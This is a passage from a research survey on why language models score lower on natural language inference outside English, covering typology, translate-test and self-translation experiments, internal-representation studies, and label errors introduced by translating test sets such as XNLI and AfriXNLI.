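AfriXNLI gives little support to the simple idea that models do better in languages structured like English. Amharic and Oromo, unlike English, put the verb last, yet GPT-4o scores above 71% in each, well above its average for African languages. Word structure can be compared across six languages that all use Latin letters and have similar amounts of web text. Xhosa, Shona, Zulu and Sesotho belong to the Bantu branch of Niger-Congo and express much of their grammar with prefixes and suffixes, while Igbo and Yoruba belong to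 other branches and have much simpler word forms. GPT-4o averages 70.7% in the four Bantu languages and 66.4% in Igbo and Yoruba. AfroXLMR-76L shows a similar difference, but LLaMa 3.1 70B scores three points lower in the Bantu languages, so simpler word forms like those of English give no consistent advantage here.

XNLI covers a wider range of language families. In Lai and colleagues' results, ChatGPT scores higher on languages written in Latin script than on the rest, and the same is true of Indo-European languages. The table, which excludes English, shows these differences before and after adjusting for the logarithm of each language's share of Common Crawl with a linear regression.

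| Comparison across 14 languages | Raw difference (points) | After accounting for web text | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin script against other scripts | 6.3 | 4.6 | −0.3 to 9.5 |
| Indo-European against other families | 4.5 | 2.7 | −2.8 to 8.1 |

Both differences shrink, and both intervals include zero. A Latin-script advantage of around five points is still plausible, but it may not come from the script itself. The three highest-scoring languages, Spanish, French and German, use Latin script but are also Indo-European languages of western Europe. Greek and Bulgarian, which use other scripts, average 57.8%, slightly above the 56.3% for Turkish and Vietnamese, which use Latin script and have more web text. In the script regression, ten times as much text is associated with a gain of about six points. At that rate, the difference in text between Hindi and Urdu would account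 for roughly four of the five points between them.

Closeness to English also predicted accuracy poorly in a task very similar to NLI. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages to equal degrees* (Moskvina, Montero and colleagues, 2026) gave three models short scenarios in 12 languages, each followed by a yes-or-no question. For example, one question asked whether Mary deceived Lucy, given the scenario "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary". Humans scored between 94% and 98% in every language, so differences in question difficulty can't explain much of the variation in the models' scores.

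GPT-4o scored 94% in Spanish, 92% in Catalan and 89% in Chinese, but only 82% in English, 77% in Dutch, a close relative of English, and 59% in Japanese, its lowest score. All three models were more accurate in languages with vocabulary closer to Spanish. Closeness to English had a much weaker effect, and GPT-4o was slightly less accurate in languages closer to English. The number of speakers mattered more among languages with non-Latin scripts. Perhaps a small language like Catalan benefits from text in larger related languages that share its script.

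The evidence for these patterns is weaker than the very small p-values make it appear. Moskvina and colleagues chose Spanish as a reference point after seeing how well models performed in it. Their regressions on language features also treated thousands of answers as independent, without allowing for other differences between languages. For questions about language features, the effective sample size is closer to 12.

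*DEPART* (Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues, 2026) considered more of these factors together, using results from seven open models on 15 tests in up to 63 languages, though none of the tests was NLI. Resource class, script, family and measures of distance from English together accounted for 79% of the variation between languages on tests of understanding, and 92% on tests of reasoning. These percentages describe how well the features predict scores as a group, not how much each one matters.

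When Uppadhyay and colleagues estimated separate effects, resource class had a clear positive effect only on reasoning. The intervals for fertility and for syntactic, phonological and geographic distance all included zero. Fertility's effect on reasoning also varied by about six points between models, so an average can obscure a real drop in performance for some of them. The distance measures overlap heavily with script and family, so their separate effects are hard to estimate. For instance, if only one language in a sample uses the Thai script, a regression cannot separate the script's effect from that of anything else unusual about Thai.

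The strongest predictor in this analysis was the similarity between a model's internal representations of a language and those of English. An increase of one standard deviation in similarity was associated with scores 6.5 points higher on understanding and 9.4 points higher on reasoning. But a shared script, similar grammar or more training text could each increase this similarity, so including it in the regression may hide part of their effects.

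Studies of other tasks differ on which features matter most. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (2026) found that the size of a language's Wikipedia best predicted accuracy for all three models, followed by the language's resource level. Similarity to English mattered less. *Information Loss in LLMs' Multilingual Translation* (2025) found that difference in script was among the strongest predictors of translation quality for both Llama 2 and GPT-4. However, translation scores partly measure whether a model can spell words correctly in the other script, which NLI doesn't require.

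Artificial languages avoid much of the overlap between features. Deshpande, Talukdar and Narasimhan (2021), in *When is BERT Multilingual?*, made altered copies of four natural languages by changing their script, word order or syntax, then measured how well encoders transferred a task from the original to the copy. A lack of shared word pieces significantly reduced transfer when the word order also differed. Differences in script and grammar can therefore reinforce each other's effects, which a regression that only adds up their separate effects would miss. On NLI, transfer also correlated strongly with how well the representations of matching words aligned (ρ = 0.94).

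## Do models fail to understand the sentences or fail to draw the inference?

More training text in a language, or a familiar script, could make sentences easier for a model to understand. But a model can understand two sentences and still mislabel the relation between them. Suppose it labels "You can leave" as contradicting a Swahili premise that means "You don't have to stay there." It may have misunderstood the premise by missing the negation, or it may have understood both sentences and drawn the wrong inference.

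The usual way to tell these two failures apart is to give the model an English translation of the sentences, a method called translate-test. If the model doesn't understand the original sentences, translation should recover most of the accuracy it loses outside English. If it draws inferences poorly in any language, translation should make little difference.

A gain from translation can also have another cause. A model may understand Swahili well enough to translate it, but apply inference skills learned mostly from English less reliably to Swahili text. Comparing the model's own translations with outside ones helps separate the two causes. If the model's own translation raises its accuracy, the model understood more than its direct answers showed. If only an outside translation helps, the model probably didn't understand the sentences well. A perfect human translation of an AfriXNLI pair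 would restore the original English, so a model's accuracy in English is roughly its accuracy with perfect translation.

### AfriXNLI translated into English

Adelani and colleagues translated the AfriXNLI pairs into English with NLLB-200, a translation model with 3.3 billion parameters, and tested the same models again. The table shows averages over the 16 African languages.

| Model | In-language test (%) | Translate-test (%) | Change (points) |
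|---|---|---|---|
| Command-R | 43.4 | 57.0 | +13.6 |
| LLaMa 3.1 8B | 36.6 | 43.6 | +7.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 42.8 | 49.0 | +6.2 |
| LLaMa 3.1 70B | 38.0 | 42.8 | +4.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 54.2 | 56.7 | +2.5 |
| Aya-101 | 51.5 | 50.2 | −1.3 |
| Claude Opus | 58.1 | 56.4 | −1.7 |
| AfroXLMR-76L | 65.7 | 63.6 | −2.1 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 59.5 | 57.0 | −2.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 59.4 | 49.9 | −9.5 |
| GPT-4o | 64.3 | 52.1 | −12.2 |

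Translation helped most of the models that did badly in African languages. Gemma 2 27B gained 16.5 points in Oromo and 11.2 in Twi, where it had scored close to chance, but lost about a point in Swahili and Hausa, its two best African languages. This pattern is consistent with a failure to understand the sentences.

With English translations, Gemma recovered only a quarter of its 25-point gap, which seems low if understanding is the main obstacle. But the translations contain errors, and AfroXLMR-76L's scores give a rough idea of how much they matter. It scored 88.2% on the original English pairs and 63.6% on the English translations, keeping 55% of its above-chance accuracy. Gemma kept 28% of its above-chance accuracy in the African languages and 46% with translations, so it gained a good part of what translations of this quality seem to allow.

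Every model for which Adelani and colleagues list results by language stayed at chance on the Lingala pairs translated by NLLB-200. Yet GPT-4o scored 54.4% on AfriMMLU's four-option questions after NLLB-200 translated them from Lingala. NLLB-200 can evidently translate the language, which makes a fault in the original Lingala NLI items more likely.

### Why GPT-4o's fall is ambiguous

The simplest explanation for GPT-4o's 12-point fall, that it reads African languages better than NLLB-200 translates them, is incomplete. GPT-4o and AfroXLMR-76L score within a point of each other on the original English, but GPT-4o is 11.5 points behind on the translated pairs. Even in French, which is easy for translation software, GPT-4o fell from 82.3% to 73.8%. AfroXLMR-76L stayed at about 83%, so the French translations must have kept most of the information needed to choose a label.

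GPT-4o and AfroXLMR-76L may respond differently to slightly awkward English. If a translator uses different words for the same thing in the premise and the hypothesis, GPT-4o might label the pair neutral. AfroXLMR-76L, which was trained on NLI pairs, may rely on cues that remain even in a clumsy translation. Recall for each label would help to test this.

An older OpenAI model, gpt-3.5-turbo, shows a similar pattern on XNLI. Huang and colleagues found that it averaged 52.6% with a basic prompt and 52.2% after Google Translate had put the pairs into English, but scored 65.4% on the original English.

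A translate-test score can also fall for reasons unrelated to translation. LLaMaX 3 8B, a version of LLaMa trained further on 100 languages, dropped from 40.8% to exactly 33.3%, probably because the prompt led it to give every pair the same label.

### When the model translates for itself

In *Do Multilingual Language Models Think Better in English?*, Etxaniz, Azkune and colleagues (2023) tested whether models do better when they first translate the input into English themselves. They gave each model four example translations and had it translate the premise and hypothesis separately. The same model then labelled the translated pair. They compared the results with those from labelling the original pair directly and from labelling a translation by NLLB-200.

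| Model | Direct (%) | Own translation (%) | NLLB-200 translation (%) | Original English (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGLM 7.5B | 44.0 | 48.9 | 50.7 | 53.9 |
| LLaMA 7B | 37.1 | 43.0 | 48.6 | 51.1 |
| LLaMA 13B | 34.2 | 35.1 | 35.1 | 35.7 |
| LLaMA 30B | 37.0 | 43.5 | 46.1 | 47.9 |

The first three columns are averages over the 14 XNLI languages other than English. LLaMA 13B barely beats chance even in English, so language is not its main problem and translation has almost no gap to close. The other three models closed between 42% and 60% of their gap with English by using their own translations, so they had understood more than their direct answers showed.

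The results for individual languages are more informative. These are for LLaMA 30B, which scored 47.9% in English.

| Language | Direct (%) | Own translation (%) | NLLB-200 translation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 40.4 | 48.1 | 47.7 |
| Russian | 38.2 | 47.3 | 46.3 |
| Chinese | 33.6 | 44.3 | 46.6 |
| Hindi | 36.6 | 41.4 | 45.7 |
| Urdu | 34.3 | 38.9 | 43.8 |
| Thai | 34.0 | 37.4 | 45.0 |
| Swahili | 34.2 | 37.3 | 44.8 |

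In Spanish and Russian, LLaMA's own translation closes nearly the whole gap and works as well as NLLB-200's. The model can understand these languages but doesn't fully use that ability when it answers directly. In Swahili, LLaMA's own translation adds 3 points and NLLB-200's adds more than 10, so most of the loss there comes from poor understanding.

Differences between the prompts may explain part of the gain from self-translation. Etxaniz and colleagues used a prompt machine-translated into each language, including the label words, for direct answers, but used the English prompt after self-translation. XGLM scored between 33.4% and 33.7% in Arabic at all four sizes they tested, which looks more like the result of a faulty prompt than of an inability to read Arabic. It had similar trouble in Chinese. Without those two languages, XGLM 7.5B's gain from self-translation falls from 4.9 points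 to 3.5.

Mondshine, Paz-Argaman and Tsarfaty (2025), in *Beyond English*, tried to separate failures to understand the sentences from failures to draw the inference by translating the instruction, the sentences and the solved examples independently. With GPT-3.5-Turbo on 11 XNLI languages, the best mixture of English and the original language beat a fully English prompt in every language, and beat a fully untranslated prompt in every language except Turkish, where they tied. But the best mixture was picked from several prompts tested on only 250 pairs, so chance inflates its score. The best Swahili prompt reached 73%, above the model's 69% in English.

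Their correlations use all the prompts and are a better guide. Whether the premise and hypothesis were in English had no significant relation to accuracy in any of the 11 languages. English examples had a weak but significant association with higher accuracy in five. For this model, translating the sentences doesn't seem to have been the main source of improvement.

Newer models may gain less from translating. *Left Behind* (Beibitkhan, 2026) gave eight models 50 questions in Kazakh and Mongolian and compared their direct answers with those they gave by translating the question into English, answering it, and translating the answer back. Five models trained mainly on English, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, scored about one point lower when they translated. Qwen3 and DeepSeek V3.2 together gained 2.2 points in Kazakh and 4.3 in Mongolian. These were general questions rather than NLI,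 and the scores also counted fluency and completeness, so differences of this size are only suggestive.

### Restating and reasoning in English

The longer prompt that Huang and colleagues tested, cross-lingual-thought prompting, asks the model to restate the sentences in English. It also tells the model to act as an expert in the task and language, work step by step, and answer in a fixed form. The table shows zero-shot results on XNLI.

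| Model | Prompt | English (%) | Other 14 languages (%) | Gap (points) | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo | Basic | 65.4 | 51.7 | 13.7 | 57% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | Cross-lingual-thought | 74.4 | 64.9 | 9.5 | 77% |
| text-davinci-003 | Basic | 63.6 | 52.6 | 11.0 | 64% |
| text-davinci-003 | Cross-lingual-thought | 77.4 | 61.4 | 16.0 | 64% |

Both models improved in every language, but the accuracy gap between languages narrowed for one model and widened for the other. English accuracy rose by 9 and 14 points even though English sentences need no translation, so much of the benefit must come from clearer instructions or a better answer format.

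Huang and colleagues also tested gpt-3.5-turbo in Hindi and Vietnamese while removing parts of the prompt one at a time. Without the instruction to restate the sentences in English, accuracy fell by 5.2 points in Hindi and 2.6 in Vietnamese. The full prompt had added more than 12 points in each language, so restating accounts for less than half of the gain. Removing the instruction to work step by step raised accuracy slightly in both languages. Restating is a form of self-translation, and its benefit again suggests that the model understood Hindi better than its direct answers indicated.

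### Do models work in English internally?

If a model already converts other languages into something like English, an explicit translation may add little. Researchers look for this conversion with the logit lens. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer revises a list of numbers for every token. After the last layer, the model multiplies those numbers by a matrix to score each token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies this scoring step to an earlier layer, which shows what the model would write if it stopped there. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) illustrates the method with Llama writing a French sentence about a boat on a calm lake. The early layers give mostly meaningless tokens, and readable words appear from the middle layers onward.

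In 2024, Wendler and colleagues applied the method to Llama 2 and found that the middle layers often favoured the English word for a concept before the last layers switched to the output language. This suggests that the model represents meaning in a form close to English, at least in its middle layers.

It is less clear what the English words mean, because the logit lens can only return tokens from the vocabulary. In a model trained mostly on English, the closest token to a language-neutral concept may be an English one. Models trained on a more even mixture of languages are therefore a useful comparison. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) examines a multilingual model by adding up the probabilities of a word and its synonyms in each of 13 languages at every layer, with a threshold of 0.1 to reduce false matches. A high score for English would still show only that the representation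 resembles English, not that the model needs English to reach its answer.

Changing a model's internal activity is a more direct test. *Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that if a model depends on one internal language, disrupting that language should lower its performance. Researchers have made similar changes to models doing NLI, mostly to try to raise accuracy.

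### Altering language-specific neurons

A neuron in a language model is a unit whose activity changes with the text. Some neurons are active mainly for one language, and strengthening them might improve the model's understanding of that language. Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo 12B in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*.

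One of their two methods for finding such neurons uses entropy, which measures how evenly a neuron's activity is spread over languages:

entropy = −Σ *p* log *p*

Here *p* is how often the neuron is active in one language, divided by the total for all the languages. A neuron that is active in only one language has an entropy of zero. The other method picks neurons by how strongly they activate, without comparing languages.

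The researchers trained both models on 100,000 English NLI pairs and tested them in Vietnamese, Hindi and Urdu. During the test, they set the chosen neurons to their average activity, to a high or low value, or to zero. The table gives the best and worst of the eight results for each language.

| Model | Language | Unaltered (%) | Best altered (%) | Worst altered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | Vietnamese | 80.5 | 79.8 | 77.4 |
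| Llama 3.1 | Hindi | 75.0 | 75.2 | 71.8 |
| Llama 3.1 | Urdu | 70.0 | 70.4 | 68.5 |
| Mistral Nemo | Vietnamese | 80.5 | 81.1 | 40.7 |
| Mistral Nemo | Hindi | 76.1 | 74.9 | 66.3 |
| Mistral Nemo | Urdu | 66.8 | 67.0 | 61.3 |

Altering the neurons raised only seven of the 48 scores, by at most 0.6 points. Training them on NLI didn't help either, and training randomly chosen neurons gave similar results. Mondal and colleagues suspect that the neurons they targeted serve several functions, so changing them also disrupts performance on the task.

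Setting the language-specific neurons to zero made the models noticeably worse at predicting text in that language but usually had little effect on NLI accuracy. A model may need fewer of these neurons to compare two sentences than to write fluent ones. This fits the idea that models compare sentences in a representation shared across languages, but it doesn't show whether that representation is close to English.

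### Shifting activity towards the target language

Two 2026 methods change the overall pattern of activity instead of single neurons. Kirtane and Huang ran the same content through a model in English and in the target language, then averaged the differences in its activity. In the basic version of their method, they added this average to the model's activity on solved examples in English, which made that activity more like its activity on target-language text. Across 14 XNLI languages, average accuracy rose from 61.4% to 64.3% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 74.8% to 75.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 72.7% to 74.7% for Qwen2.5-14B.

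Llama improved in every language except Chinese. French and Bulgarian gained 5.4 points each, Swahili 3.6 and Urdu 1.2. Llama averaged 65.0% with examples written in the target language, so the method recovered most of the benefit of using them. The method doesn't alter the wording of the test pair, so the gain probably comes from making the examples easier to apply to the pair. Some of the gain may also come from choosing the best settings for each language. On a mathematics test, random changes of the same size added 1.4 points for Llama, compared with 4.9 for the method's changes.

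In *Strengthening Target-Language Features*, Wang and Koehn (2026) used no solved examples and instead changed the model's internal activity. They separated the activity of Gemma-3-12B into 16,384 features with a sparse autoencoder, which describes each state of a model by a small number of active features. For each language, they chose the three features that best distinguished it from the others and strengthened that contrast. Average accuracy over nine XNLI languages rose from 45.6% to 49.8% (95% confidence interval for the gain, 1.7 to 6.4 points). The gain was only 1.6 points when they used the same strength for every language instead of tuning it for each.

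French, Spanish and Chinese gained 9 to 12 points each. Swahili gained less than two, Thai and Turkish didn't change, and German lost 2.5. Gemma surely understands Spanish better than Swahili, so it is odd that the largest gains came in the languages it should have the least trouble with.

Wang and Koehn altered only the last layer, at the last position before the answer, which may explain their result. The model had already processed both sentences by then, so the change could affect which label it chose but could not improve how it processed them. The original scores also ranged only from 42.3% in Swahili to 47.5% in Turkish, so the prompt or a bias towards one label may have been limiting accuracy in every language.

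### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long series of steps before answering, usually in English even when the question is in another language. Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?*, divided this process into understanding the question, reasoning about it and writing the answer. To remove errors of understanding, they began the model's reasoning with the dataset's correct English version of the question. The table shows Qwen3-4B's accuracy on a set of school-level mathematics problems.

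| Language | Original question only (%) | With correct English version (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 96.5 | 95.2 |
| German | 88.0 | 89.6 |
| Japanese | 85.3 | 91.5 |
| Bengali | 83.2 | 94.4 |
| Telugu | 69.9 | 87.7 |
| Swahili | 29.3 | 88.0 |

The English version removed most of the gap in Swahili and Telugu but little of the smaller one in German. Taking the answer from the reasoning instead of the final response made almost no difference, so writing the answer was not the problem. Translations by GPT-4.1 worked nearly as well as the correct versions, raising Swahili to 85.3%. Across ten languages and five models, a model's reasoning performance in a language, relative to the best language, correlated strongly with how well it translated that language into English (*r* = 0.95).

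These results are strong evidence that Qwen3-4B misreads Swahili. They don't show that understanding is the only obstacle in general, because a model that reasons in English faces much the same reasoning task whatever the question's language. Reasoning in the question's language can add other errors. *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (2025) found that conceptual mistakes made up 14% of errors on Telugu questions when models reasoned in English and 28% when they reasoned in Telugu. On Latvian questions, comprehension failures made up about 34% of errors either way.

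*Beg to Differ* (2025) gives another reason not to attribute the gap only to models misunderstanding the sentences. Accuracy fell from about 80% in high-resource languages to 70% in low-resource ones, but the match between a model's reasoning and its answer worsened much faster, even when the answer was correct. A small accuracy gap can therefore hide reasoning that doesn't support the answer.

Reasoning therefore doesn't remove the gap by itself. Even with long reasoning, Qwen3-4B was 67 points worse in Swahili than in English. Kang and colleagues found smaller gaps for gpt-oss-20b, a larger reasoning model from OpenAI. They tested only mathematics and science, where a misread number can make an answer wrong, and long reasoning may help less on NLI. In Huang and colleagues' tests on XNLI, telling the models to think step by step raised gpt-3.5-turbo's average by 2.2 points and lowered text-davinci-003's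 by 0.3 points, although both models are much older than today's reasoning models.

### Which explanation fits which models?

Training on English NLI pairs improves a model's inference without teaching it any new Hindi or Urdu. Comparing two sets of results for Llama 3.1 8B gives a rough idea of how much this helps. Kirtane and Huang gave the instruction-tuned version six English examples in the prompt, while Mondal and colleagues trained the model on 100,000 English pairs.

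| Language | Prompted (%) | Trained on English pairs (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 64.1 | 80.5 | 16.4 |
| Hindi | 61.4 | 75.0 | 13.6 |
| Urdu | 55.1 | 70.0 | 14.9 |

In all three languages, accuracy is about 15 points higher after training, so the prompted model was far from the limit of what it could understand. But Urdu remains about ten points behind Vietnamese. Weak inference, or trouble with the prompt, seems to lower scores in every language, while differences in understanding better explain the gap between languages.

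The evidence suggests that open models trained mainly on English fail to understand the sentences in low-resource languages. Translations from outside the model help Gemma 2 27B and Command-R in African languages, and they help LLaMA 30B in Swahili much more than its own translations do. In Spanish and Russian, LLaMA understands the sentences well enough but doesn't fully use that understanding when it answers directly.

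The question is still open for GPT-4o. Researchers could settle much of it by having GPT-4o translate the AfriXNLI pairs into English and then label its own translations in a separate conversation. Accuracy close to its 89.2% in English would mean it understands the African languages but doesn't fully apply its inference skills to them. If accuracy stayed near 64%, researchers would need to test AfroXLMR-76L on the same translations. A high score would suggest that the problem is how GPT-4o handles translated English, while a low score would suggest errors in GPT-4o's reading or in the test items.

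## Do translated test sets ask the same question in every language?

A label copied from English is right in Urdu only if the translation keeps every detail the label depends on. If a detail is lost, a model can give the correct answer for the Urdu sentences and still be marked wrong. Accuracy figures don't distinguish this from a failure to understand Urdu.

### How translation makes a label wrong

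Suppose a translator loses the past tense in a premise:

| Version | Premise | Hypothesis | Correct label | Label in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | He paid the rent. | The landlord has the money. | Entailment | Entailment |
| Translation | He pays the rent. | The landlord has the money. | Neutral | Entailment |

If "He has paid the rent" is translated as "He pays the rent", the sentence still identifies who is responsible for the rent, but it no longer entails that the landlord has received it. A model that correctly answers "neutral" for the translation is marked wrong because the test keeps the original label. Losing a quantifier can have the same effect. "All the guests left early" entails "Nobody stayed to the end", but "Guests left early" doesn't. Losing a negation can reverse the label, since "You don't have to stay there" entails "You can leave" and "You have to stay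 there" contradicts it.

Heredia and colleagues found such errors in the machine-translated draft of the Basque test. The translation put "I was still scared" in the present tense and changed "No, I live off campus" to "I don't live off campus". The most frequent error turned an entailment or a contradiction into a neutral pair.

Professional translators also make mistakes that change a sentence's meaning. *Translation Errors Significantly Impact Low-Resource Languages in Cross-Lingual Learning* (Agrawal, Fazili and Jyothi, 2024) gives examples from the human translations in XNLI. In Urdu, "a pretty scary day" became "a beautiful day", which no longer contradicts "It was a relaxing day". In Hindi, "they were done speaking" became "they were speaking".

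A little algebra shows how much these faults can cost. Let *a* be a model's accuracy on sound pairs, *w* the share of pairs with a wrong label, and *b* the share of those wrong labels that the model's answer happens to match. Then

measured accuracy = *a* − *w* × (*a* − *b*)

If a model labels 89% of sound pairs correctly and matches only 5% of the wrong labels, having wrong labels on 6% of the pairs lowers its score by five points. A model that guesses loses nothing, because it matches about a third of the labels whether they are right or wrong. Faulty labels therefore lower the scores of the best models the most, and they leave a gap that better reading can't close.

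Even a faithful translation can change the correct label. *Can Large Language Models Robustly Perform Natural Language Inference for Japanese Comparatives?* (Mikami, Matsuoka and Yanaka, 2025) discusses the premise "Taro is heavier than Jiro or Saburo". In English this can mean that Taro is heavier than both, so it entails "Taro is heavier than Jiro". The Japanese sentence doesn't have that reading, so the correct label is neutral. An instruction-tuned LLaMa 3.1 70B got every problem of this kind wrong, even when the prompt included a solved example of the same pattern. Llama models tended to answer "entailment" on these problems, so a test with labels copied from English would have marked that answer correct.

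Tense causes a similar difficulty in Burmese. Speakers often leave the past tense unmarked, and Htet and Dras told their translators to do the same in conversational sentences. This makes the Burmese more natural, but a reader who sees only two isolated sentences has few other clues about when something happened.

### What people say when they relabel the translations

People can find faulty labels by labeling the translated pairs without seeing the original answers. Conneau and colleagues did this for XNLI in 2018, with two bilingual annotators and 100 pairs each in English and French. The annotators recovered the original label for 85% of the English pairs and 83% of the French ones, and the researchers concluded that the translations had lost no information.

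That conclusion was too broad. With samples of 100, the true difference could be between about 8 points in favour of French and 12 points in favour of English. French is also one of the easiest of the 14 languages to find good translators for. Agrawal and colleagues repeated the check with native speakers of Hindi and Urdu, using 200 pairs in each language, and Htet and Dras did the same for Burmese with four annotators.

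| Translation | English pairs: original label recovered (%) | Translated pairs: original label recovered (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, human | 85 | 83 | 2 |
| Burmese, human | 71.3 | 63.3 | 8 |
| Hindi, human | 90.5 | 66.5 | 24 |
| Urdu, human | 90.5 | 60 | 30.5 |
| Hindi, Google Translate | 90.5 | 80 | 10.5 |
| Urdu, Google Translate | 90.5 | 71 | 19.5 |

By this measure, native speakers have larger accuracy gaps than the 15 points in Hindi and 22 in Urdu that Dey and colleagues found for GPT-4. Those gaps therefore can't show that GPT-4 understands the sentences less well than a native speaker. If translation errors mostly change the correct label to neutral, some of GPT-4's extra neutral answers in Hindi could also be correct readings of faulty sentences.

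The mismatch doesn't mean that 40% of XNLI's Urdu labels are faulty. XLM-R, trained on English NLI, matches 74% of them, which would be hard if so many were unrelated to the text. The annotators also often disagreed with each other. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance, was 0.64 in English but only 0.43 in Hindi and 0.37 in Urdu. In most disputed pairs, one annotator chose neutral and the other didn't. Some of the mismatch may come from annotators applying a stricter standard than the original American crowdworkers.

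The comparison with Google Translate is more informative because the task and the language stay the same. The machine translations kept the original label more often than XNLI's human translations did, by 13.5 points in Hindi and 11 in Urdu. With 200 pairs, chance would not easily explain either difference. In these two languages at least, the human translations seem to have lost meaning that machine translation would have kept.

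### Words that no longer match

Translation can also make a pair harder without changing its label. For example, the premise "A doctor examined the boy" entails the hypothesis "A doctor saw the boy". A Spanish translator who works on the two sentences separately might write "médico" and "niño" in the premise but "doctor" and "chico" in the hypothesis. Both translations are fine and the label is still entailment, but the sentences now share fewer words.

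Word overlap is a useful clue in English NLI data because people often write an entailed hypothesis by leaving out part of the premise. Models therefore learn to associate shared words with entailment. In *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning*, Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2020) found that translating the premise and hypothesis independently can reduce this overlap, and that the models of the time were highly sensitive to the change. By accounting for such effects, they improved on the best XNLI results by 4.3 points with translation into English and by 2.8 points with cross-lingual transfer.

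One remedy is to train on English sentences that software has translated into another language and back, which gives the training text some of the same features as the translated test. Agrawal and colleagues trained XLM-R this way, using Spanish. English accuracy barely changed, from 89.3% to 89.2%, but the average for the other 14 languages rose from 79.9% to 81.7%, and the gap fell from 9.4 points to 7.5. The training added no Thai or Urdu, so the part of the gap that closed came from the style of the training text rather than from a lack of ability in those languages.

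These results are for trained encoders. A prompted model may not have learned the same shortcut, but inconsistent wording could still make it less likely to treat two sentences as describing the same people.

### Replacing the human translations

Agrawal and colleagues then tested how large the gaps would be if machines had translated XNLI. They translated the English test pairs with Google Translate, then tested XLM-R on those translations and on the same translations converted back into English. They also tested it on the human translations, both as written and machine-translated into English. The table gives accuracy for the version of XLM-R trained on ordinary English pairs, which scored 89.3% on the original English test pairs.

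| Language | Human translation (%) | Human translation put into English (%) | Machine translation (%) | Machine translation put back into English (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 83.5 | 83.7 | 85.3 | 86.6 |
| Spanish | 84.8 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 86.8 |
| Hindi | 77.2 | 79.2 | 82.1 | 85.1 |
| Urdu | 74.0 | 73.6 | 81.8 | 84.8 |
| Swahili | 72.7 | 71.9 | 77.3 | 83.6 |
| Average of 14 | 79.9 | 79.9 | 83.6 | 85.4 |

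The paper's main figures compare the last column with the better of the two human-translation columns. By this comparison, replacing the human translations raised accuracy by 10.9 points in Swahili, 10.8 in Urdu, 2.9 in French and 2.0 in Spanish. For the version of XLM-R trained on back-translated English, Agrawal and colleagues report that the average gap fell from 7 points to 2.7, though the first figure includes English in the average and would be 7.5 without it. They conclude that earlier work had greatly overestimated the gap for low-resource languages.

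Machine-translated text may be easier, however, because it tends to be literal and to use the same word each time, which preserves the overlap between premise and hypothesis. This objection is strongest against the figures for text translated back into English. When one system translates a sentence in both directions, it often returns something close to the original, even if the Urdu in between was awkward. XLM-R also reads English in this test, so it scores 84.8% "in Urdu" without reading any Urdu. The 2.7-point gap mostly measures how much translating English text into another language and back degrades it.

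It is fairer to compare human and machine translations that XLM-R reads in the target language. Replacing the human translations with machine ones raises accuracy by 7.8 points in Urdu, 4.9 in Hindi and 4.6 in Swahili, but by 1.8 in French and 1.1 in Spanish. For the better-trained version, the replacement cuts the average gap from 7.5 points to 4.5, a reduction of about two-fifths, compared with nearly two-thirds for the round trip. The difference is greatest in Swahili, where the gap falls from 14.5 points to 10.3 in the target language but to 3.8 after the round trip.

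Some of the remaining rise may come from easier text. If machine translation made text equally easier in every language, the French and Spanish results would suggest a benefit of no more than one or two points, and most of the Urdu rise would come from better translations. But literal text might help more in languages that XLM-R handles less well, because it stays closer to English. Native speakers gain nothing from literal wording, yet they recovered more labels from the machine translations in Hindi and Urdu, so better translation explains at least part of the rise in those two languages. Agrawal and colleagues did not have the Swahili relabeled, so its 4.6-point rise could reflect mistakes by the human translators, easier text or both.

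Machine translation is also a doubtful standard for Swahili. In *When Opposite Premises Translate Identically*, Wang and Hu (2026) took short English statements, added or removed a "not", and translated each version separately. If both translations are the same, at least one must be wrong. With three translation models, this happened for 63, 113 and 67 of 710 pairs in Swahili, but for at most five in Spanish. Many of the statements had underscores between words, which may have caused errors, so the rate for ordinary sentences could be lower. LaBSE, an automatic check that compares meanings across languages, accepted both translations in 78 of the 113 cases. High automatic quality scores are therefore weak evidence that a translated NLI pair still has the right label.

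### What correcting the translations changes

Correcting the translations and retesting the same model measures more directly how much translation errors lower accuracy. Heredia and colleagues did this in Basque, testing models on a machine-translated test set before and after professionals edited it.

| Model | Machine translation (%) | After correction (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-RoBERTa large, trained on English NLI | 75.4 | 81.1 | +5.7 |
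| Latxa, prompted | 47.8 | 50.9 | +3.1 |
| BLOOM, prompted | 47.5 | 49.5 | +2.0 |
| XGLM, prompted | 46.7 | 48.1 | +1.4 |

Machine-translated text is evidently not always easier. The edited text probably keeps much of the machine's literal style, so most of the rise should come from restoring the meaning. The strongest model gains the most, as the formula above predicts. The Basque results also show how much the translation system matters, since Heredia and colleagues used different software from Agrawal and colleagues.

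Htet and Dras started with human translations into Burmese. Local researchers and students, who used English mainly for academic work, produced the first version and checked one another's translations, but they missed many errors. Htet and Dras then recruited two freelancers and eight bilingual volunteers who had studied or worked in English-speaking countries to revise all the translations.

The revisers found translations that took "Indians" to mean people from India where the text could have meant Native Americans, and that rendered "Scotches on the rocks" and "the whole nine yards" word for word. They also found names spelled inconsistently. In NLI, a name spelled differently in the premise and the hypothesis can look like two different people, so the two sentences may no longer be related.

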